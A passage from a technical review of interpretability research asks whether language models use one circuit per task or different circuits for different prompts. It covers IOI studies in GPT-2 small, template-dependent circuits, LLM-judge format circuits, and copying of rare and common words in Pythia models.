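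Longer training may make circuits less consistent between prompts. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and measured how much of a prompt's circuit consisted of components that recurred in at least 95% of the task's prompts. This share was 44% to 67%, depending on the task, during the first 32 billion tokens, and 0% to 26% from about 400 billion tokens to the end of the main training run. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues followed training for only 300 billion tokens, so their study covers only part of that period.

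### Prompts that should defeat the IOI procedure

The published IOI procedure depends on one name appearing twice and the other once. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote two kinds of prompt on which this procedure should fail.

- DoubleIO: the usual IOI prompt about John and Mary, with "Mary was happy" inserted after the opening clause and "John gave a drink to" made into a sentence of its own. Both names now occur twice, so suppressing repeated names leaves no answer.
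- TripleIO: the same prompt with "Mary sat on a bench" added before the last sentence. "Mary" now occurs three times and "John" twice, so a procedure that suppresses the most frequent name should answer "John".

GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" on about 89% of DoubleIO prompts. Nainani and colleagues ran the published 26-head circuit on its own, using 200 prompts of each kind. Faithfulness is the circuit's margin divided by the full model's margin.

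| | Full model's margin | Published circuit's margin | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit was almost perfectly accurate on all three kinds of prompt, and it did better than the model it was supposed to explain on the two kinds where it should have failed.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test a circuit in isolation, which is to replace every connection outside it with its average value. In ordinary IOI prompts, only "John" repeats, so the published circuit includes a path through the duplicate token heads to the end of the prompt only for the second "John". In the full model, the second "Mary" in a DoubleIO prompt also reaches those heads. In the isolated circuit, an average replaces that signal, so the heads receive information about only one repeated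 name, which is always the wrong answer. The S-inhibition heads then suppress "John", and the name movers copy "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject.

The attention patterns fit this explanation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 change in the same way. But two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 small usually gets these prompts right.

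A faithfulness score above 1 revealed a problem with the circuit's transfer. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the circuit generalised perfectly.

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the original patching analysis on the new prompts to find the circuits GPT-2 small uses for them. They found the same 26 heads each time. The circuit for ordinary IOI has 110 edges. The DoubleIO circuit adds 10, all carrying information from the second "Mary", and the TripleIO circuit adds another 10 from the third. The edge overlap with the published circuit is therefore 110/120, or 0.92, for DoubleIO and 110/130, or 0.85, for TripleIO. The enlarged circuits reached faithfulness scores of 0.77 and 0.78.

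The researchers built these circuits by starting from the published one and restoring paths to it, which makes a high overlap more likely. Their search of all the model's heads is better evidence of reuse than the overlap figures, because they found no new name movers or S-inhibition heads with a substantial effect. The enlarged circuits are still incomplete, since their margin is more than a fifth smaller than the model's.

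*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), a single-author preprint, adds another small piece of evidence. Patching head 9.9 into a corrupted IOI run gave a recovery score of 1.02 on standard prompts and 0.96 on reworded ones. This result covers only one head, but it is a name mover central to the published account.

These studies suggest that GPT-2 small uses a stable set of heads, at least for a few variants of one task. They also weaken the account of what the heads do. The rule "suppress the repeated name" gives no answer on DoubleIO prompts, where both names are repeated, yet the same heads produce the right answer most of the time. Suppressing the most recently repeated name would work on all three kinds of prompt, because "John" is always the last name before the blank, but this rule can't fully explain the model's behaviour either. Nainani and colleagues found that the model's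 margin on DoubleIO prompts was higher when "Mary" came before "John" in the opening clause, and that head 2.2, a previous token head, mostly attends to whichever name comes first. They did not explain how the model chooses between two repeated names, leaving that to later work.

The name-order result shows that a small change in the input can affect the output while the list of heads stays the same. A defender of the one-circuit view can count this as a success, since one circuit can respond differently to different inputs. But if a circuit is only a list of heads, that list may stay the same under every rewording without explaining why the rewording mattered.

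### Whether a task's circuit serves only that task

Early evidence on whether circuits are specific to one task came from comparing related tasks. As Li and Subramani recount, Merullo and colleagues (2024) compared the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects, and found that 78% of the attention heads were the same. Other researchers found shared parts among tasks that continue a sequence and among tasks that edit strings. They took this as evidence that the tasks share an algorithm. On that view, a circuit corresponds to an operation that several tasks can use, such as picking one item from a list of candidates.

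Circuits may also share components because every task needs them. Only tests on unrelated tasks can distinguish this explanation from the previous one. Li and Subramani therefore ablated each of their six task circuits in turn and measured accuracy on all six tasks. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus its average loss when they ablate each of the other five. With EAP-IG, this gap was the 0.7 percentage points mentioned earlier, and replacing activations with averages instead of zeros raised it only to 1.6. With RelP, it was 5.4 points, but nearly all of that came from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. The gaps in the other three models were between −1.0 and 1.1.

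The main cause is that circuits for different tasks overlap. Pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, counting components rather than edges. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.23, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. In the Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits for IOI and for logical expressions were identical, so ablating either one must do the same damage.

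This lack of specificity could be an artefact of keeping a fixed 10% of components, which leaves room for a lot of general machinery alongside a small task-specific part. Li and Subramani tested this by splitting each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive components. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task usually hurt the other tasks at least as much as that task, but ablating those exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. General machinery obscuring a task-specific part therefore does not seem to explain the lack of specificity on the other five tasks.

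In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. From the end of the prompt, one of these heads directed 76% of its attention to the marker that opens the text, a common pattern that seems to depend little on the prompt's content. Another, head 15.18, attended to the tokens each task depended on. It directed 47% of its attention to the names in IOI prompts, 47% to the true and false values in logical expressions, and 34% to the digits in addition problems. Such a head can be essential to IOI without being specific to it, and ablating it would harm several tasks for the same reason.

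Edges may be more specific to a task than components are. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half of the tasks were formal, meaning they concerned the form of language, such as subject–verb agreement. The others were functional and required abilities such as reasoning or knowledge of the world. Some neuroscientists hold that the human brain has a network for language separate from its machinery for reasoning. If language models had a similar division, the formal circuits should overlap with one another and not with the functional ones.

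The formal and functional circuits overlapped little, but the formal circuits also overlapped little with one another. In transfer tests, however, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits did better on other functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks may share mechanisms even though there is no single formal network. This specificity is weak because it separates broad families of tasks rather than individual tasks.

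Their low overlap need not contradict Li and Subramani's 0.56, because the two studies counted different things. Two circuits can use the same heads but have different edges, because the heads may pass information along different routes. In the earlier comparison of capitals and categories, two circuits shared more than half of their components, although edge overlap between unlike tasks was often below 0.15. Ablating a whole head removes all of its connections, so Li and Subramani's experiment couldn't have detected specificity at the level of edges.

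Smaller units were more specific. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons, the specificity gap rose to 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP, although few neurons recurred between prompts. They also tried features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations using a small number of active features. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept. In Gemma 2 2B, features were about as specific as neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for heads and MLP blocks.

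The IOI results suggest why so few features recur. Ablating the 256 features that appeared in at least half of the IOI circuits left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own circuit cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani infer that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Munigety found features in GPT-2 small that respond to particular names, and a feature for "Mary" can't recur in a prompt that doesn't contain that name. Low feature reuse may therefore partly reflect a change of names, even if the model follows the same steps.

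Standard tests of a circuit would not reveal whether it is specific to one task. According to Li and Subramani, Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed statistical tests of whether a circuit is necessary, whether it is sufficient, and whether it contains anything superfluous. A set of general-purpose components could pass the first two tests on many tasks. Li and Subramani therefore warn that editing a weight matrix to change one behaviour may change others that depend on the same matrix.

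At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the one-circuit view therefore holds as a claim about reuse. A model uses largely the same components for prompts in one format, and GPT-2 small does so for at least two further variants of IOI. Those components mostly aren't specific to the task. Tigges and colleagues also found that the procedure stayed the same when the components carrying it out changed during training.

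## The view that different prompts use different circuits

Some researchers hold that the circuit depends on the prompt, or at least on its template, because two prompts could use the same attention heads but feed them different information. Researchers have also compared only a few prompt formats, and a new one might use other parts of the model.

The way models learn gives some reason to expect different prompts to use different circuits. If one set of connections handles a common sentence pattern and a second set handles another, both reduce the model's prediction error, and the training objective doesn't directly reward merging them. A small model has less room for duplicates, but GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges could still hold several circuits of a few hundred edges each.

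### Tracing a circuit from one prompt

Patching is awkward for comparing individual prompts because the result depends on the corrupted prompt as well as the clean one. Franco and colleagues avoid this with ACC++, which needs only one run of the model on one ordinary prompt. It traces what made each important attention head attend where it did.

A head computes a score for each pair of positions from their residual streams. Let *x* be the stream at the position the head is working on, *y* the stream at an earlier position it could read from, and Ω the product of the head's query and key weight matrices. Then

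score = *x*ᵀΩ*y* = Σₖ σₖ (*x* · *u*ₖ)(*y* · *v*ₖ)

The right-hand side uses the singular value decomposition of Ω, a standard way to split a matrix into independent parts. Each part pairs a direction *u*ₖ at one position with a direction *v*ₖ at the other, and has strength σₖ. It contributes strongly when *x* has a large projection onto *u*ₖ and *y* has a large projection onto *v*ₖ. The parts work like channels through which earlier components can steer the head's attention, and each head in GPT-2 small has 64 of them.

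Since *x* is a sum of everything that earlier components have written, the score also splits into one contribution for each pairing of a component with a channel. Franco and colleagues treat each pairing as a candidate signal. They then:

1. start with a head that directly raises the score of the right answer, such as head 9.9 attending from the final "to" to "Mary";
2. list all the candidate signals that reach it at "to";
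3. rank them by their estimated effect on the head's attention to "Mary", using the same averaging of slopes as EAP-IG;
4. remove them in that order until the attention falls below a threshold, and keep the removed signals as edges of the circuit;
5. do the same for the signals at the positions the head reads from, and then for every head that sent one of the signals, until no heads are left to trace.

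For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to. With 20 tokens, the threshold is 12.5%, which is 2.5 times the 5% each token would get if attention were equal. A lower threshold produces a larger circuit, and Franco and colleagues have no general rule for setting it.

GPT-2 small's circuits on IOI averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges. Ablating some of their signals often changed the model's performance, while ablating random signals had much weaker effects. But ACC++ does not trace what led an MLP block to write a signal, so two prompts with identical circuits could still differ in what happens before that point.

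### Swapping two names

Researchers describe IOI prompts by the order of the names, where A is the name the model should output and B is the repeated one. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is an ABBA prompt, because its names are Mary, John, John and then the answer, Mary. Swapping the first two names makes it BABA.

Franco and colleagues used prompts balanced across two name orders and 15 wordings. They traced a circuit in each model for every prompt it answered correctly, computed the Jaccard index for each pair of circuits, and clustered similar circuits. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clusters, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference within either. Pythia-160M's circuits instead formed a larger number of small clusters that followed the wording.

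The comparison is strict, because two circuits share an edge only if the same component sends a signal to the same head through the same channel. This makes low overlap more likely, but strictness alone would not make the differences follow name order in one model and wording in the other.

To find out what separated GPT-2 small's two clusters, Franco and colleagues took the most typical circuit from each and compared the signals each head received. Many heads received similar signals in both circuits, but head 9.9 did not. Although it is a name mover in both, the signals reaching it at "to" had a negative cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in partly opposite directions.

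A language model also wrote a short label for each signal, based on the texts in which the signal was strongest. In a BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, where Kelly is the answer, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes a matching signal at "to", and the match leads head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". In an ABBA prompt the answer is the first name, so this signal can't identify it. Head 9.9 instead receives signals with vaguer labels, such as one for tokens in parallel structures that repeat or mirror an earlier element.

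The labels are the weakest part of this account. In GPT-2 small, 63% of signals had a label that fitted their strongest contexts significantly better than random contexts, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. Some of the contrast between ABBA and BABA prompts could also appear even if the model followed the same steps on both. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on where the repeated name first appeared. This position differs between the two prompt types, so the signal to head 9.9 would have to differ as well.

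Franco and colleagues repeated the experiment in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese with mGPT, a multilingual model. The components were largely the same in all four languages. The circuits clustered first by name order and then by language, so swapping two names changed the circuit more than translating the whole prompt did. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. Circuit distance correlated with syntactic distance at 0.83 and with ancestral distance at 0.88, although four languages provide only six pairs to compare.

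### Templates whose circuits barely overlap

ACC++ defines a circuit by what directs attention, so its results might not hold for circuits in the usual sense. Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested this in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) using CEAP, their variant of EAP-IG. For each task, they took 1,000 prompts from several templates and found a circuit for each prompt. They then chose a circuit size at which faithfulness differed from 1 by less than 0.2 on average, and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits.

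The clearest result came from subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates split into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits for IOI and in Pythia-160M. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is less certain because its circuits missed the faithfulness target even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's total.

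Differences among the agreement templates may explain the split. In six of the 15 sentence frames, the noun that determines the verb is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parent". The model then has the noun's number at the position where it must predict the verb. In the other nine frames the noun comes earlier, as in "The letter from the lawyers", and attention heads have to carry its number forward. A person would apply the same rule in both cases, matching the verb to its subject. A transformer has to move information between positions only in the second case, so it would be surprising if it used the same edges for both.

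Wu and colleagues draw the much broader conclusion that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in countless ways and each template may have its own circuit. If each template does, then most earlier studies, which averaged edge scores over several templates, described a mixture of circuits.

A few circuits could describe a task with an unlimited number of templates if new templates kept falling into a few groups. In GPT-2 small, the agreement templates formed two clearly separate groups. But as Wu and colleagues point out, researchers lack a principled way to tell in advance which templates belong together. Until they have one, a circuit's success on the tested templates is weak evidence that it will work on the next one.

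### When a circuit steers the wrong way

This uncertainty matters most for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by intervening on its internal components. Researchers have used circuits to improve models' mathematics and to moderate their refusals. Such an intervention could work on every test prompt and still fail in use if people phrase their requests in a way that engages a different circuit.

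Wu and colleagues illustrate the risk with two agreement prompts for GPT-2 small: "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The circuits for these prompts have 712 and 754 edges and share 164, giving a Jaccard index of 0.126. Here the margin is the total probability of verbs in the correct form minus that of verbs in the other form.

| | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
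|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first prompt, but the first prompt's circuit failed on the second, where the model favoured the wrong form of the verb. Wu and colleagues conclude that the borrowed circuit pushed the output towards that wrong form.

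The negative margin doesn't establish that the circuit pushed the wrong way. In this test, every edge outside the circuit keeps its value from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. A circuit that carried no useful information would leave the model with the corrupted prompt's margin, which is probably negative too. The margin would have to fall below that baseline to show a push in the wrong direction, and Wu and colleagues do not give the baseline for this pair. Although the example is only one pair of prompts, it does show that a circuit that works on one sentence can be useless on another that a person would treat as the same task.

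Wu and colleagues suggest using the overlap between templates' circuits to judge how far to trust an intervention. Edge overlap could still miss the kind of difference that Franco and colleagues found in head 9.9. Disabling that head should affect both name orders, because both circuits use it. Suppressing only the signal for the second item in a pair should mainly affect BABA prompts, so a researcher who tested this on BABA prompts alone would overestimate how widely it works.

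### Whether sparse training merges the circuits

Wu and colleagues regard separate circuits for separate templates as a flaw in current models. If one procedure would work for every template, a model that stores several uses more parameters than it needs. They link this to an old idea in AI that intelligence is a form of compression, which implies that a model with redundant procedures is less intelligent than it could be.

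Weight-sparse models seemed a possible remedy because sparsity might force a model to merge its circuits for different templates. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero and found that tasks had smaller circuits, which such merging could explain. Those models write Python, so Wu and colleagues used two coding tasks. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it must put a colon and a new line after "else" but not after "elif", which needs a condition first. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits from different templates, where each circuit contains about 5.2% of the edges.

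| | Quotation marks | "else" and "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million non-zero weights | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million non-zero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The fairest comparison is between the dense model and the sparse model with 3.7 million non-zero weights, because their error on new text is the most similar. In this comparison, sparsity lowered the overlap on one task and left it unchanged on the other. Among the sparse models, overlap increased as the number of non-zero weights fell. But overlap between circuits for different tasks also increased, by about as much as overlap on the quotation-mark task. A very sparse model may have fewer components to choose from and use each one for more purposes. Wu and colleagues leave open whether any real merging took place.

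Even the lowest value in the table is far above chance, which is about 0.03 for circuits of this size. Circuits for different templates overlap much more in these models than circuits for the two groups of agreement templates did in GPT-2 small, so near-zero overlap is not a general rule.

### Rewording an instruction and changing the answer format

When a language model acts as a judge, its verdict can depend on the answer format. Gemma 3 12B, for example, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked a yes/no question about whether they were similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in five open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They used a version of edge attribution patching that tracks token positions,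 and averaged the scores over 100 to 500 prompt pairs per task.

For each set of items, they traced one circuit for ratings from 1 to 5 and another for answers such as yes or no. When Gemma 3 12B judged whether sentences were grammatical, three of the 17 attention heads involved appeared in both circuits, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the yes/no circuit. For sentence similarity, ten of 25 heads appeared in both. The two formats' circuits differed most in the final layers, where the circuit for rating similarity overlapped more with the rating circuits for other tasks than with the yes/no circuit for the same sentences.

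Feldhus and colleagues propose that the shared components compute a judgement and the rest convert it into the required format. The shared components seem to serve judging in general. Gradually ablating their edges made the ratings collapse. In four of the five models, disabling the shared components reduced performance on tests of factual knowledge less than disabling a random set of the same size, with one exception among the 20 comparisons. In Gemma 3 12B, however, accuracy on clinical knowledge fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% for random sets.

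Feldhus and colleagues also tested whether a judgement could transfer from one format to the other. They recorded the activations of the shared components on prompts that produced a high rating, and inserted them into yes/no prompts that would otherwise have produced a negative answer. More than half of the verdicts changed to positive in seven of 24 combinations of model and task, but five of those seven involved Qwen2.5 7B. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the verdict changed in fewer than 5% of cases in each of the other four models. Feldhus and colleagues attribute these failures to the formatting stage, but acknowledge that the activations of the "shared" components may themselves be specific to the format.

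Rewording the instruction changed the circuits less than changing the format did. Feldhus and colleagues reworded the instructions and traced the circuits again in two models. For example, they changed "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." In a second version, they also renamed the labels in the prompt, so that "Sentence:" became "Input:". As a benchmark, they compared the circuits from two random halves of the original prompts. The table gives the Jaccard index for circuits made from the 100 highest-scoring edges.

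| | Two halves of the data | Reworded instruction | Reworded, with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, grammar | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, similarity | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, entailment | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 12B, grammar | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B, similarity | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B, entailment | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Circuits found with reworded instructions had an average overlap of 0.62, close to the 0.65 between circuits found from halves of the data. The gap was not even, and on similarity the reworded circuits overlapped 16 to 18 points less than the halves. The halves are also a lenient benchmark, because a circuit found from half the data is noisier than one found from all of it, and noise lowers the overlap. Renaming the labels clearly changed the circuit, reducing the average overlap to 0.42.

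### Why the two studies differ

Rewording probably mattered much less for the judges than templates did for GPT-2 small because the changes were of different types. A reworded instruction leaves the sentence under judgement and the possible answers unchanged, whereas the agreement templates move the noun that determines the answer and so change the route by which its grammatical number reaches the end of the prompt. When Feldhus and colleagues changed the form of the answer, circuits in the larger models diverged too. Punzo and colleagues' circuits also changed more with a new set of possible answers than with a new sample of sentences.

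Pythia-160M's IOI circuits clustered by wording, but this isn't a clear counterexample because the wordings also differ in structure. Some put both mentions of the repeated name in one sentence, and others spread them over two.

Averaging is a less convincing explanation. Feldhus and colleagues averaged scores over many prompts, which removes some of the noise in a single-prompt circuit. But Wu and colleagues' single-prompt circuits overlapped substantially within each group, so noise can't explain why they had almost no overlap between groups.

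Two other differences are harder to rule out. Feldhus and colleagues left the earliest layers out of their comparison, and rewording might have its largest effect there because those layers process the prompt's words first. The judges are also many times larger than GPT-2 small, and their developers trained them to follow instructions, which exposes a model to many phrasings of the same request. Neither study included the other's models, so the effect of size and training remains unknown.

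### Explaining one prompt at a time

If circuits depend on the prompt, researchers can explain the model's behaviour on individual prompts instead of looking for one circuit per task. The best-known examples are Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP blocks that uses features easier to interpret than neurons. Each graph covers one prompt and shows which features contributed to other features and to the answer. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

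This approach avoids averaging over prompts that the model may process differently, and it doesn't assume which prompts belong to the same task. But each explanation is partial. An attribution graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. ACC++ explains the attention but not the MLP blocks. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

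The larger drawback is the loss of generality. A graph for the Dallas prompt doesn't show that the model takes the same two steps for Oakland and Sacramento, or for Dallas in a differently worded question. Researchers have to trace those prompts separately, and they can't use the first graph to predict whether an intervention will work on the others. If every prompt needs its own explanation, researchers will have as many explanations as prompts and no general account of how the model does the task.

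Clustering recovers some generality. Franco and colleagues traced every prompt separately, then described each cluster by its most typical circuit. This gives testable predictions, such as that GPT-2 small will use the signal for the second item in a pair on BABA prompts with untested wordings. The clusters still depend on which prompts the researchers collected, and a typical circuit may omit features of other circuits in its cluster.

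Wu and colleagues go further and propose defining a task as a set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would help with steering, because it would group prompts on which an intervention should have the same effect. But it would also make a task's circuit the same across prompts by definition, since any prompt with a different circuit would count as a different task. To test whether a model has one circuit for subject–verb agreement, researchers need to define agreement without referring to the circuit.

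## The view that different circuits perform the same computation

A circuit's list of edges can change while the computation stays the same. During training, Tigges and colleagues saw new heads take over as name movers while the model went on solving IOI by the same steps. If this also happens between prompts, the template-specific circuits that Wu and colleagues and Franco and colleagues found may reflect how researchers select edges more than how the model handles each template. Makou and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view. They changed a property of the input that should not alter the procedure, found that the circuits changed anyway, and tested whether the new circuits worked differently.

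### Copying rare and common words

Makou and colleagues changed token frequency, which is how often a token occurs in a model's training text. Niu and colleagues (2025) had found that models copy rare tokens less reliably than common ones, although the rule for copying is the same. Makou and colleagues used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each token appears in it.

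In their task, Literal Sequence Copying, a prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target. For the corrupted prompts, the researchers replaced the repeated five words with other random words, so that the end of the prompt no longer matched the words before the target.

The researchers took all the words in a prompt from one of four frequency bands, which they matched for word length. Each band covers about a 3.5-fold range, so the most common words in the study occur up to 150 times as often as the rarest. A fifth condition, the control, mixed all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency. For each condition, the researchers drew three separate sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

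The four larger models copied at least 92.9% of targets correctly in every band, and each of their circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. When the researchers removed a circuit's edges from the full model, the model got at most one prompt in 225 right. Pythia-70M is a weaker test because its accuracy ranged from 30% on the rarest band to 67% on the most common.

### Overlap within and between bands

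Comparing the three sets of prompts within each band shows how much circuits differ when frequency does not change. Overlap in this table is the average Jaccard index. The accuracy columns show how well the circuits did on new prompts from their own band and from the others.

| | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
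| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits extracted from different frequency bands overlap by about 0.37, and circuits from the same band overlap by only 0.385. A typical circuit in this model has about 2,250 edges, so two circuits share roughly 1,210 edges if they come from different bands and 1,250 if they come from the same band. Nearly all of the difference between bands would therefore have appeared without any change in frequency. A researcher who extracted only one circuit per band would lack the same-band comparison and might conclude from the 0.37 overlap that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

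The remaining gap is small but probably real, since its 95% confidence interval excludes zero in all five models. Frequency affects which edges ACDC selects. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words are also somewhat bigger, and they transfer better to common words than circuits for common words do to rare ones. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones.

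### What the differing edges contribute

If a band's circuit contained machinery for that band alone, its distinctive edges should help mainly on that band. To test this, Makou and colleagues started from the universal core, which is the set of edges found in all five conditions. They added one band's specific edges and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. Then

transfer efficiency = mean gain on the other bands / gain on the edges' own band

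A transfer efficiency of 100% means that the added edges raise accuracy equally on every band, and a value near 0% means that they raise it only on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, so transfer efficiency was 97%. It was 81% in Pythia-70M and between 93% and 96% in the other three models. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03.

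These gains look too large to come from edges unique to one band. In every model, they equal the whole difference in accuracy between the universal core and the complete circuit, yet Makou and colleagues report that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing once the widely shared edges are in place. The researchers probably added every edge in a band's circuit outside the universal core, including edges shared by two, three or four conditions. These shared edges should help on several bands, so transfer efficiency is weaker evidence than it first appears. The accuracy columns in the table do not depend on how the researchers sorted the edges, and they show that complete circuits work almost as well on other bands as on their own.

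The universal core is not enough to do the task, since it recovers 71% of the complete circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M and only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. A looser core, made of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. The universal core does contain most of the heads expected to do the copying. These include previous token heads, which record what came before each word, and induction heads, which use that record to find the earlier occurrence of a sequence and copy what followed it. In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core contains all 25 heads with the typical induction attention pattern.

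A band's own edges still give a small advantage in accuracy, of 0.016 to 0.029, which is statistically significant in all five models. Makou and colleagues regard this advantage as a by-product of filling ablated edges with values from corrupted prompts. When they set those edges to zero instead, it fell to 0.012 or less, but the three largest models then gave almost no correct answers, so there was little to compare. With average values, the advantage in those three models was 0.05 to 0.07, but it varied too much to be statistically significant. A weak preference for particular bands is therefore still possible, though it would be small compared with the gains that carry over.

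ACDC itself does not seem to have caused the result. EAP-IG selected quite different edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.28 to 0.60 against ACDC's circuits of the same size, and its circuits had to be 1.5 to 5 times larger than ACDC's to reach half of the model's accuracy. Even then, they did only 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points better on their own band than on others.

### Swapping internal states between bands

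Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states between bands, a test that does not depend on any extracted circuit. They ran the full model on a prompt of rare words, replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt of common words, and checked whether the model then gave the second prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, and the success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

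This is good evidence that the models store the answer in the same form whatever its frequency. It is weaker evidence that they reach the answer in the same way, because the swaps worked best in late layers, at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M and layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. By then the stream may already contain the answer, which two different procedures could have produced. Swaps in the first three layers never transferred the target.

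The researchers did find one difference in how the models process rare and common words. They converted the residual stream into token probabilities after each layer to see when the prediction settled. It settled 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61–72% for common words. The extracted circuits had nearly the same timing as the full models. The cause of the delay for rare words is unknown, but the delay shows that a circuit that works on every frequency band may still process the bands differently.

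### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Suppose ACDC keeps the edge from head A to head B but drops the edges from A to heads C and D. Edge-level evaluation, which Makou and colleagues used for all the results above, lets A's clean output reach only B. Source-level evaluation restores all the edges out of A because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit, so C and D also receive A's clean output through edges that ACDC dropped.

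Source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. The universal core of Pythia-1.4B scored about 0.12 at edge level and 0.97 at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the gap was 22 points. The universal core is incomplete by design, so these gaps do not represent the usual error for a published circuit.

Source-level evaluation also hides differences between circuits. It treats two circuits with the same source heads but entirely different edges as identical, so a transfer test between them can't fail. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate whole components in this way, including Tigges and colleagues' study of IOI during training.

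The high source-level score also suggests that the heads in Pythia-1.4B's universal core are nearly the right ones for copying, and that extractions differ mostly in which of those heads' connections ACDC keeps. That would fit the earlier finding that heads and MLP blocks recur across prompts much more than smaller units do.

### A task with two different rules

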